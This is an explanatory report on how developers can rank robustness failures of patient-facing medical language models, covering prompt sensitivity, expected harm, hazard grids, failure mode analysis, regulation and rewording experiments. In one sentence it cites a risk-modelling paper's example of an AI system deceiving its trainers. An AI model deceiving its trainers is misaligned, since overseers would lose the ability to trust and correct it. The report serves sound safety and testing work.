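# Ranking robustness failures in patient-facing medical language models to guide testing and monitoring

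## What has to be ranked, and why not everything can be tested

A patient-facing medical language model is a program that generates text in reply to what a person types, and whose answers reach patients or the public without a clinician first approving each one. People ask such models about symptoms, test results and medicines. The answers can fail in many ways. For example, a model can miss a heart attack, give a dose for a drug that does not exist, or change its advice because of a spelling mistake. Developers cannot test for every failure in every situation, so they have to rank failures by how badly each one harms patients and how many patients it affects, and focus most of their testing and monitoring on the failures that rank highest.

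### Systems that answer patients directly

Anyone can describe a symptom to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and get an answer without signing up for a health product. More than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI began letting adults in the United States link their medical records and Apple Health data so that its answers can draw on past results and current medicines.

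Pharmacies and retailers have their own assistants. Amazon's assistant answers questions such as which allergy medicines are safe with a customer's current prescriptions, and forwards renewal requests to a clinician at One Medical, its primary-care business. Chen and Pais's *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy* describes an earlier, narrower assistant that the pharmacy launched for customer support in March 2024. The pharmacy chain CVS planned to try an assistant for prescriptions and checkups with a small group of customers before widening access later in 2026, according to Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026).

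In use, these products overlap. When OpenAI first tried its health product as a separate space inside ChatGPT, more than 70% of the health conversations among people with access still took place outside that space. A developer who tested only the health product would have missed most of those conversations.

Hospitals use similar models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor or nurse reads each draft before sending it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians nearly always had to edit these drafts. A clinician who notices a wrong dose in a draft can correct it before the patient sees it. A patient-facing model sends its answer straight to the patient, who asked because they did not know the answer and so may not notice the error.

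A pilot in Utah gives some idea of how much the clinician's check catches. Software from the company Doctronic evaluates requests to renew existing prescriptions, and physicians review its recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and physicians wanted more information, such as a lab result, in 9% of those cases. That is six or seven of every 100 requests.

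Physician review may be temporary. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a plan under which physicians review only the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. A second Utah pilot, for acne creams and gels, reduces review in stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) explains that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10% once a month. When physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the software's errors start to reach patients directly, even if the software has not changed.

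### Robustness, prompt sensitivity and knowledge robustness

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when its inputs or conditions differ from those it was built or tested on. For example, suppose developers tested a model mainly on questions about adults. A tester sends it "My husband has had a fever of 39°C since last night, what should I do?" and then "My five-week-old has had a fever of 39°C since last night, what should I do?" The correct answers differ because a fever in a baby that young needs urgent medical assessment, and a robust model gives good advice in both cases.

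Prompt sensitivity is a narrower problem, in which the model's answer changes because the wording, tone, spelling or format of a message changes, even though the medical content stays the same. For example, the original message might be "I have had a tight feeling in my chest since this morning and my left arm aches. Should I see someone?" and the altered version "chest feels tite since this mornin n my left arm akes, shud i see sum1". Both patients report the same symptoms and need the same advice.

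Knowledge robustness is how well a model's medical knowledge holds up when entities, relations or facts in its input or training data are altered, missing or false. A tester could take the question "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" and replace ibuprofen with an invented drug, "Mordavexin". A sound model replies that it cannot identify the drug and that the patient should check the packet. The tester could also falsify the relation between two real drugs, as in "Ibuprofen cancels out warfarin, so how much can I take?", when the combination actually raises the risk of bleeding. False facts can also come from linked records. OpenAI warns users of its record-linked product that a medicine may stay on the list after they have stopped taking it.

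A deliberate change of this sort to a test input is called a perturbation, and the two kinds call for opposite results. The advice should stay the same when a tester rewords a message, but it should change when a tester swaps a real drug for an invented one. A model that ignored most of what patients typed could do very well on the first test and very badly on the second, and a single "robustness score" that averaged the two would hide this. A changed answer can also be an improvement, since the model may have got the tidy message wrong and the misspelt one right.

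### The failures that compete with them

ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its 2026 list of health technology hazards, as TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reported. That places chatbots above other technologies. A developer still has to decide which chatbot failures to look for first, and there are at least six candidates besides the two above:

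- Missed emergencies. The patient describes a warning sign and the model suggests waiting, or a routine appointment. This is under-triage: directing a patient to less urgent care than the condition requires.
- Omitted advice, or errors of omission. Everything in the answer is true, but it leaves out something the patient needed, such as the maximum daily dose. (An error of commission is the reverse: the model gives advice that it should not have given.)
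- Invented facts, such as a made-up dose or study, in reply to a perfectly ordinary question.
- Unequal performance between groups, for instance worse answers for older patients than for younger ones.
- Drift over long conversations. A model that knew about a penicillin allergy in the second message may recommend a penicillin in the tenth.
- Breakdown after a model update, when a new version fails on cases that the old one handled.

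*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) includes some of these failures in its long list of robustness concepts. How the failures arise matters more than the label, and several of them need no perturbation. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians check the company's health answers for faults that include missed red flags, failure to ask for missing context, and advice that does not fit the local health system. All of these can occur when the patient writes clearly and gets every fact right.

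The list can also lead to double counting. Suppose a model misses a heart attack because the patient misspelt "chest". One tester might file this under prompt sensitivity and another under missed emergencies, although only one patient was harmed. The spelling mistake is the trigger, the feature of the conversation that makes the failure possible, and the missed emergency is the failure mode, the way the system goes wrong. Developers can avoid double counting by ranking pairs of triggers and failure modes, such as "misspelt message, missed emergency" and "misspelt message, slightly different advice on rest". Prompt sensitivity then has no single place in the ranking, because the same trigger can lead to both serious and minor failures.

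### The arithmetic of testing everything

Suppose a developer wants to cover 200 medical conditions, each in 20 wordings, for 10 groups of patients. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different answer the next time, and the developer runs each case five times. That gives

200 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 200,000 conversations,

each with one message and one answer.

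A computer can produce these answers fairly easily, but judging them is hard. At five minutes an answer, one physician would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed about 700,000 example responses by June 2026. This one round of testing would require more than a quarter as many reviews. Software can do much of the grading, but someone then has to check the software.

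Real conversations also go on after the first answer. The pharmacy chatbot that Xian and colleagues use as an example must handle up to 12 turns. If a turn is one message from the patient, and the patient can continue in only three ways at each of the 11 turns after the first, every opening message branches into 3¹¹ = 177,147 conversations, and the 200,000 cases become about 35 billion. Combinations of medicines also add many cases. The Doctronic pilot covers 190 medicines, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and these make 17,955 pairs to check for interactions, without counting reworded questions or combinations of three or more drugs.

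Even a full grid would not find every failure. If a model fails on a particular case once in 100 times, five runs of that case will miss the failure about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The results would also become outdated quickly. For example, OpenAI released one new model to its free users in March 2026 and another in May.

In practice, developers test far less than a full grid. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical models, including image models, and found no robustness assessment for about 31%. They think working out how every type of user interaction might degrade performance would take too many resources, and they borrow the practice of testing the most important cases first from software engineering. Amazon also prioritized certain cases before it launched its assistant. Its clinical team ran artificial conversations on clinical safety, emergency response and compliance,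 and the company required the assistant to do at least as well as clinicians on safety-critical decisions. Amazon's announcement gives neither the number of conversations nor the failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well this choice of cases worked.

### Expected harm

To compare a common nuisance with a rare catastrophe, a developer needs one unit for both. Expected harm supplies it:

expected harm = conversations × trigger share × failure rate given the trigger × chance the patient acts on the answer × severity weight

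Each term answers a different question, and different people have to go out and find the answer.

| Term | What it measures | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Health conversations in a given period | Companies and researchers with usage data |
| Trigger share | The fraction of those conversations that contain the trigger | The same, by sampling and classifying conversations |
| Failure rate given the trigger | How often the model fails when the trigger is there | Experimenters who perturb messages or write test cases |
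| Chance the patient acts | How often people follow the failed answer | Researchers who run trials with people |
| Severity weight | A number for how bad the harm would be | Physicians who grade failed answers |

The first two terms multiply to give exposure, the number of conversations in which a failure's trigger occurs. Exposure can also be expressed as a share or as a number of patients, which will be lower than the number of conversations if the same patients return. Severity is how bad the harm would be if a patient acted on the failed answer. In under-triage, acting on the answer usually means staying at home, so a trial has to record what people did not do as well as what they did.

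Staff who monitor a deployed system can correct any of the five terms. They can also find failures that nobody anticipated, which are missing from the ranking and so have no estimate of expected harm.

People often report the third term, the failure rate, as if it were the whole risk. It measures how often the model goes wrong under given conditions, but the risk also depends on how many patients meet those conditions, what they do next and how badly it hurts them. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. This is good news if the company's monitors are accurate, but it doesn't show how much harm the remaining errors cause. The remaining flags could concern trivia or doses, and a monitor for false statements would presumably miss advice that the model left out.

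In Utah's pilot, physicians wanted more information in 9% of the renewals that the software recommended. In an earlier update on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements between software and clinicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied those analyses itself, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, fairly frequent disagreements carried little danger, and a model that missed one stroke in 100 could easily do more harm with a much lower failure rate.

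The product has two weaknesses. First, the severity weight involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many rashes are as bad as one death, and the answer can change the order of the ranking. Second, and easier to overlook, the terms have to describe the same conversations. If acutely ill people make more typing errors than people with a mild cold, a developer who multiplies the failure rate for all misspelt messages by the average severity of all health questions will underestimate the harm. The developer can correct this by splitting the trigger and estimating "misspelt message with a warning symptom" separately from "misspelt message about a cold", but every split adds a row to the ranking and leaves fewer real conversations for estimating each one.

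## Robustness specifications and hazard scores drawn up by experts

Before release, a developer has no logs of real conversations and no record of what patients did with the answers, so most terms of expected harm are unknown. Expert judgement can partly substitute for this data. Experts can list the situations in which the model has to work, so that testers know what to try, and score each failure for severity and likelihood to set the order of testing. Makers of medical devices have scored hazards for decades. Xian and colleagues proposed lists of situations for biomedical models in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2025.

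### What developers publish about robustness

Xian and colleagues surveyed biomedical foundation models, which are large models trained on biomedical data and adapted to many tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models and thin evidence for the rest. The most common evidence, reported for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. They call this a convenient proxy and not a guarantee, because how the datasets relate to one another is usually unknown. Two sets of exam questions, for example, may share a style and even some questions, so doing well on both may be little more evidence of robustness than doing well on one.

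Developers ran stronger tests on fewer models, using data from external sites for 9.8%, deliberately shifted data for 5.9% and synthetic data for 3.9%. These percentages fit a sample of 51 models, in which 5.9% is three models. The survey covers published evidence across many biomedical fields, and companies may test more than they publish, so it doesn't measure how well developers test patient-facing models in private.

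### Tests that start from threats and tests that start from use

Xian and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing test cases. In a threat-based test, the tester limits how much an input may change, then searches within that limit for a version that makes the model fail. For text, the limit is often an edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one message into another.

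A limit on edit distance lets the tester aim for a precise guarantee, such as "no change of up to three characters alters the advice". But edit distance is a poor measure of medical meaning. A single edit turns "15 mg" into "150 mg", a dose ten times larger, while changing "I am having trouble breathing" to "cant get enough air" takes many edits and leaves the meaning the same. Most of the variants the search covers are also ones that patients would never type. A message of 100 lower-case letters has roughly 5,000 variants that are one edit away.

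A priority-based test starts from what is likely to go wrong in use. The tester names a mechanism that could degrade performance and a measure of performance that the model must maintain. For example, the mechanism might be patients leaving out medicines they already take, and the measure might be how often the model asks about them before recommending a drug. Xian and colleagues would test typing errors and distracting medical details before random strings of characters. The two approaches overlap, since a realistic typing error is also a small edit.

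*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the complaint that tests are unrealistic. Two physicians judged whether each of 33 studies of the robustness of medical language models imitated a plausible clinical situation. Only 11 did so throughout, and another three mixed plausible and implausible tests. The physicians usually judged a test implausible because it used deceptive input that would not come up in ordinary care. However, they counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician could have asked the question. Patients ask different questions, so a developer of a patient-facing model would need to repeat the exercise with patients' messages in mind.

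Xian and colleagues argue that, for efficiency, priority-based testing need only protect performance against the problems that people commonly anticipate in use. This favors common problems and can miss rare ones that are fatal. It also leaves out problems that nobody anticipated, which a wide threat-based search might find by accident. Xian and colleagues say that developers can use both approaches.

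### The debt to software testing

Xian and colleagues borrow a practice that software engineers call test-case prioritisation, citing a 2001 paper on it by Rothermel, Untch, Chu and Harrold. Programmers rerun old tests whenever they change a program, to check that the change has not broken anything. This takes a long time for a large program, so they first run the tests most likely to reveal a fault. In a set of 1,000 one-minute tests, moving the test that reveals the fault from 900th place to 10th lets the programmers find the fault in ten minutes instead of 15 hours.

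Programmers can often work out a good order for their tests from the program itself, because they know which lines they changed and which tests run those lines. This is harder with language models, because retraining changes a very large number of parameters at once, and a developer cannot tell from them whether advice about asthma has become worse. An obvious alternative is to order the tests by the harm each failure would do.

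### The pharmacy specification

Xian and colleagues call the list of priorities for one task a robustness specification. They give two examples, one for software that drafts reports on MRI scans and one for a pharmacy chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines and can generate a medication request. The pharmacy specification has nine scenarios, and the right-hand column of the table gives examples of what a tester might try in each.

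| Scenario in the specification | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 turns of conversation about primary-care medicines | The patient mentions an allergy early and asks for a product much later |
| Specialised vocabulary, including products of major drug companies | The patient uses a brand name |
| Partly missing patient information | The patient does not give an age |
| Drug combinations, recommended quantities and dosage limits | The patient takes two products that both contain paracetamol |
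| Adverse drug interactions and patient history | A patient with a stomach ulcer asks for ibuprofen |
| Stock availability and provider preference | The usual product has run out |
| Limited prescription authority | The patient asks for an antibiotic |
| Paraphrases and typing errors | The patient misspells the name of a drug |
| Off-topic requests and non-existent drugs | The patient asks about an invented drug |

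The specification also allows the chatbot to decline if the patient will not give enough information, and requires it to decline requests for prescription drugs. This is useful because counting every refusal as a failure would push the developer towards a chatbot that always answers.

The list contains no emergency warning signs. For example, a man might ask for something for heartburn and add that the pressure in his chest has spread to his jaw. An antacid may be in stock, within the dosage limit and free of interactions with his other medicines, but the chatbot should still tell him to call an ambulance. A thoughtful tester could include this case under "patient history", but nothing in the list would prompt them to write it. This is a serious gap for a pharmacy chatbot because people often go to a pharmacy first with symptoms they think are minor.

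The list is also unranked. Stock availability, drug interactions, paraphrases and typing errors get one line each. Xian and colleagues write that the chatbot "has been extensively tested" under these scenarios, but they do not say how many tests that means or what score counts as a pass. They borrow the selection of important cases from test-case prioritisation but not the ranking. A developer can therefore learn from the specification what to test but not how much, and a team that divided its tests equally would put as much effort into stock availability as into dangerous drug interactions.

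The paper presents the list as an illustration. Under its proposal, professional communities would endorse the real specifications, and developers would update them as risk assessments change. UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI* (2025), a summary from the university where most of the paper's authors work, describes the first step as identifying the most critical failure scenarios for a clinical task, but the paper gives no procedure for doing this.

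Neither average nor worst-case scores reflect how severe the harm from a failure would be. If a model passes 98% of the tests in each of eight scenarios and 70% in a ninth, its average is about 95%, which hides the weak result. In their supplement, Xian and colleagues recommend worst-case measures for high-risk settings, which would reveal the 70%. But the worst-case score would be the same whether the model scored 70% on stock availability or on drug interactions, so someone has to judge the severity of the harm to tell the two apart.

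### Severity grids and hazard logs

Makers of medical devices begin with severity. ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, is the international standard for managing the risks of these devices. Under the standard, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, decide which risks are acceptable, introduce controls and check the risk that remains. They continue this work throughout the life of the device.

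The standard separates a hazard from the harm it may cause. In a chatbot, the hazard might be false reassurance about a fever. The hazardous situation arises when the parent of a five-week-old reads the answer and waits, and the harm is an untreated infection. Recording the whole chain in one entry helps prevent double counting, because it keeps the trigger and the failure mode together.

A team usually estimates a risk by placing it on a grid. The following grid is typical and comes from BSO (2026), the organisation that provides business services to Northern Ireland's health service. The team picks a row for the consequence and a column for the likelihood, then multiplies the row's number by the column's.

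| | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Major (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Minor (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Organisations define the rows in words. In ELFT's *Appendix 6 risk grading matrix* (2022), from an NHS trust in East London, a score of 1 for patient safety means minimal injury that needs little or no treatment. (Physicians who grade chatbot answers use severity scales of their own.)

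The columns need definitions too, and this is harder for a chatbot than for a hospital ward. Likelihood can mean the chance of a failure in one conversation or the chance that it happens to anyone this year. MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the British defence ministry, allows bands in words, such as "remote", or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities per year. Numbers are much safer for a chatbot, because a failure that affects one health conversation in 100,000 sounds rare but would affect about 3,000 people a week if each of the more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions weekly had one such conversation. A team might put this failure in the first column if it considers single conversations and in the last if it considers the whole service.

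The team then records each hazard in a hazard log, a maintained record of the hazard, its risk rating, its controls and the risk that remains. An entry for the feverish baby might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | False reassurance about fever in a baby under three months |
| Possible harm | A serious infection goes untreated |
| Rating before controls | Catastrophic (5) × possible (3) = 15 |
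| Control | The software asks for the age of any feverish child and shows emergency advice for young babies |
| Rating after controls | Catastrophic (5) × unlikely (2) = 10 |
| Remaining risk | Parents who give no age or the wrong age |

The control lowers the likelihood but not the severity, since the infection is just as dangerous if the parent still waits. The tester can also use the last row to write the next case, a message that does not mention the baby's age.

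In England, the standard DCB0129 covers this kind of work for manufacturers of health software. The current version, 4.2 from 2018, requires them to manage clinical risks proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The companion standard, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals and practices that use the software.

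Both ISO 14971 and DCB0129 are older than today's chatbots, and the guidance does not yet cover them. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes it as the first technical specification of its kind. But the abstract from ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A manufacturer of a patient-facing model can still follow ISO 14971, but has to work out without this guidance what counts as a hazard in free conversation.

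### Failure mode and effects analysis

A grid has two scores per hazard. Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers and hospitals also use, adds a third. A team goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could fail, why, and what would follow. It then scores every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Severity: how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence: how often the failure happens.
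- Detectability: how likely the failure is to escape notice. A high score means that people would probably miss it.

The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* does all of this in ordinary spreadsheets so that people without technical training can check it. This is an advantage because anyone who disagrees with a ranking can find the score they disagree with.

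The multiplication is much harder to defend. Consider two failures of a chatbot:

- A fatal error that rarely happens and that someone usually catches: 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.
- A minor error that happens more often and that people miss more often: 2 × 4 × 5 = 40.

The method ranks them as equals. In fact, 21 different combinations of scores give 40, and their severities range from 1 to 10.

The numbers on these scales are ordinal, so they give only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy, similarly cautions that its scores are assigned by experts and are not direct measurements of physical risk. If a team relabelled its top severity score from 10 to 100, the order of the severities would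 stay the same, but the fatal error's score would rise from 40 to 400.

Real quantities show what the tie conceals. Suppose an occurrence score of 2 means one case in 10,000 and a score of 4 means one in 1,000. Suppose also that people miss 1% of failures with a detectability score of 2, and 10% of failures with a score of 5. If a death counts as much as 10,000 minor injuries, the expected harm per case, in minor injuries, is

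fatal error: 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.01

minor error: 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

and the fatal error is 100 times worse. If a death counted as only 50 minor injuries, the minor error would be twice as bad as the fatal one. Few people would accept a weight of 50, but a team that multiplies ordinal scores never has to state its weight, so nobody can object to it.

Grids, too, can give very different hazards the same score. On the BSO grid, a rare catastrophe and an almost certain but negligible problem both score 5. Different schemes can also rate a similar catastrophe differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example of an AI system that deceives its trainers, with catastrophic severity and a "low but non-zero" occurrence, and calls the resulting score extreme. On the BSO grid, a catastrophic and unlikely event would score 10 out of 25.

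Detectability causes a further problem for patient-facing models. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*, a hospital study of how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory, scores detectability by whether staff would notice a failure before the next step or before it does harm. The laboratory can send back an unlabelled sample, but a chatbot's wrong advice goes directly to the patient, who may have no way of noticing the error. Even if staff find it in the logs a week later, the patient may already have acted on it. If the team gives nearly every medical error a 10 for detectability, that score stops affecting the ranking, which then depends only on the other two scores, as it would in a grid.

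A team can keep the useful part of the method without multiplying the scores. It can list the failure modes, sort them by severity, and then estimate frequencies within each severity level as ranges, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations". This takes more work than choosing a number from 1 to 10, but experimenters and analysts can later show that an estimate was wrong.

### Published scores for medical language models

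Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, scored eight kinds of harm from 0 to 10, separately for patients and for clinicians. They gave prevalence and severity equal weight.

| Harm | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or data security | 9 | 8 |
| Misinformation or hallucination | 8 | 7 |
| Diagnostic error and overreliance | 7 | 8 |
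| Disruption of care, such as delay or overuse | 7 | 6 |
| Bias and inequity | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of trust | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear liability | 4 | 8 |
| Loss of skills | none | 7 |

The evidence behind the scores is uneven. For misinformation, Moëll and Sand Aronsson cite rates from about 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to more than 60% on open-ended clinical cases. They used the riskier setting where studies disagreed this widely, because they considered it closer to real use. This choice can greatly affect the ranking. The table does not give prevalence and severity separately, but suppose the score works like an average of the two and misinformation scores 8 on both. Lowering its prevalence score to 2 would then reduce its overall score to (2 + 8) / 2 = 5, below bias.

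The top score for patients, 9 for privacy, is based on breaches of 133 million American health records in 2023, mostly through cloud services and vendors' platforms. A developer would need to know how often chatbot conversations leak, which this figure doesn't measure.

The table also has smaller problems. It gives patients no score for loss of skills, while the text gives them a 2. One study of emergency cases supports the rows on both diagnostic error and disruption of care, so a single wrong answer about urgency could count in both, and perhaps in the misinformation row too. Moëll and Sand Aronsson say that the scores are ordinal and meant to guide effort, not to be precise. Read that way, the table is a reasonable reminder to take privacy seriously, but it can't be used to weigh prompt sensitivity against missed emergencies, because neither has its own row.

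A single row for misinformation is also too broad for ranking. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol count equally in a hallucination rate, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. When they audited five models on 100 orthodontic questions, they therefore sorted the answers into severity tiers. A developer scoring hazards could do the same by giving invented references and invented doses separate entries.

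In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort the tasks an intensive-care clinician might give a language model into three tiers, without calculating a score. The tier depends on how much harm an error could do, whether the resulting decision is reversible, and how much clinical judgement the decision takes.

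- Tier 1 covers tasks such as drafting discharge summaries, where errors are easy to spot and undo.
- Tier 2 covers tasks that inform a clinician's thinking, such as summarising guidelines. The clinician has to check the output against a reliable source.
- Tier 3 covers drug doses, ventilator settings, prognosis, triage and similar decisions. The authors consider language models inappropriate here outside closely supervised research or pilots.

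Rating whether a harm is reversible, as well as how severe it is, helps. A patient can stop taking an unnecessary antacid, but a patient who waits at home during a stroke cannot recover the lost brain tissue. Because the tiers put consequences first, no amount of convenience or frequency can outweigh an irreversible injury, which avoids the problem of the two 40s.

The six authors searched literature up to January 2025 and discussed the tier boundaries until they reached consensus. They describe the result as a basis for future research, not a guideline ready for use, and nobody has yet shown that units following it harm fewer patients. The framework also ranks tasks rather than the failures within them. Tier 3, for example, contains both a slightly wrong ventilator setting and a fatal triage decision.

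The tiers are harder to apply to patient-facing models, because the lower tiers depend on a clinician who checks the output. Without one, errors are no longer easy to spot, and some tasks would have to move to a higher tier. Triage is already in the highest tier, and a patient-facing model does triage whenever someone asks "Should I go to hospital?" Applied strictly, the tiers would rule out answering the question that many patients most want to ask. Devanand and colleagues also warn of "tier creep", in which a clinician starts with a harmless task and gradually moves to a dangerous one. Patients can do this within two messages, for example by asking what a potassium result means and then whether to stop a tablet. A developer therefore can't assign a single tier to a whole product, or even to a whole conversation.

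### What the law requires before release

Whether a developer has to carry out any of this analysis depends largely on what the developer says the product is for.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The article does not list specific failures or set a pass mark, and Xian and colleagues see robustness specifications as a way to fill in the missing detail. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026, the date Xian and colleagues give. The duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already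 regulate.

Xian and colleagues also write that the Act classes biomedical and healthcare models as high-risk. The high-risk category in the Act as passed in 2024 is narrower. It covers medical devices that need assessment by an outside body and certain listed uses, including the triage of emergency patients. A general chatbot that also answers health questions does not automatically fall into either group.

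American law also classifies software by its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 the law has exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals, so a symptom checker for patients does not qualify. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) likewise looks at the purpose the manufacturer gives in its labelling, instructions and advertising.

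Intended use determines how a whole product is classified, while hazard scores rank the individual failures within it. Suppose a company sells the same language model as two products, a general assistant and a symptom checker. Given the same message, both can miss the same heart attack. Only the symptom checker is clearly a medical device for which the company must produce a risk analysis before release, yet far more people may describe their chest pain to the general assistant.

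Developers who want to sell to the NHS face a separate requirement, DCB0129, which NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes as legally required. NHS England adds that work under ISO 14971 does not replace it. The current legal duty is somewhat weaker, because health bodies must only "have regard to" the standards, according to the documents for the national review. Laws that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind health bodies and software suppliers. The review's public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and all the groups identified AI governance as a gap. DCB0129 applies to software for use in health and care services, so it probably would not cover a chatbot that a patient opens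 at home without NHS involvement.

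## Experiments that reword the patient's message

Experts who score hazards have to guess how often a model will fail. For prompt sensitivity, experimenters can measure the failure rate by rewording patients' messages and counting how often the model's recommendation changes.

### How the experiments work

The experimenter collects patients' messages and asks the model the same question about each one, for example whether the patient should see a clinician. The experimenter then rewrites the messages and asks again. Each rewrite usually changes one feature:

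- Spelling and layout, such as typing errors, extra spaces or all capitals.
- Tone. The patient sounds more dramatic ("really bad") or less sure ("I think it might be").
- Gender cues. "She" becomes "he", or a neutral word replaces both. Experimenters first remove cases in which sex matters medically, such as pregnancy.
- Format. A written case becomes a conversation or a summary.
- Language, through translation.

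Some changes look like rewording but add information. In a test of ChatGPT Health, for example, some messages mentioned a person who played down the symptoms, which added that person's opinion as well as changing the wording.

Experimenters can count changed recommendations or measure accuracy, and the two can give different results. Suppose that, across 100 cases, a rewrite turns eight right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones. The model changed 12 answers, but its accuracy fell by only four points. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer for every case, which usually must come from physicians.

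### Why the unchanged message has to run more than once

A model can give different answers to the same message by chance. If it recommends hospital in 90% of its answers to a message, two answers to that message will differ on whether to recommend hospital 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

Suppose typing errors lower the 90% to 70%. One answer to the original message and one to the misspelt version will then differ 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Without a baseline, an experimenter would attribute all 34% to the spelling. Subtracting the 18% baseline leaves 16 points, which is much closer to the true drop of 20 points. With many runs of each version, the experimenter can compare 90% with 70% directly, without the subtraction.

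Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, used agreement between answers to the same question as a baseline. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form ("Does it work?") or a negative form ("Does it not work?"). Another model classified each answer as reporting that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 72.0% of the time.

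The differently framed pairs disagreed 28.0% of the time, but 23.8% would probably have disagreed anyway, so the framing added about four percentage points. The effect is statistically clear, and it grew when the simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several turns, but it is a small part of the total disagreement.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested only the effect of repeating a question in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, then asked the same questions again several days later in new conversations. Respiratory physicians judged whether the two answers to each question would lead the patient to do the same thing.

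| Chatbot | Pairs with the same clinical advice | Pairs with a major change in urgency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 5.3% |

A major change means a difference of at least two steps on a five-step scale of urgency, or a switch between emergency care and routine or home care. Xiao and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had altered the chatbots between the two rounds, so some differences may reflect those alterations rather than chance. They also warn that a chatbot can give the same wrong advice every time.

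Some experimenters reduce noise by running each message three times and keeping the majority answer. This makes the effect of wording easier to measure, but it hides failures that patients would encounter. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. A patient gets only one answer, so the developer needs the 90% figure to estimate expected harm.

### Physicians and models on the same reworded cases

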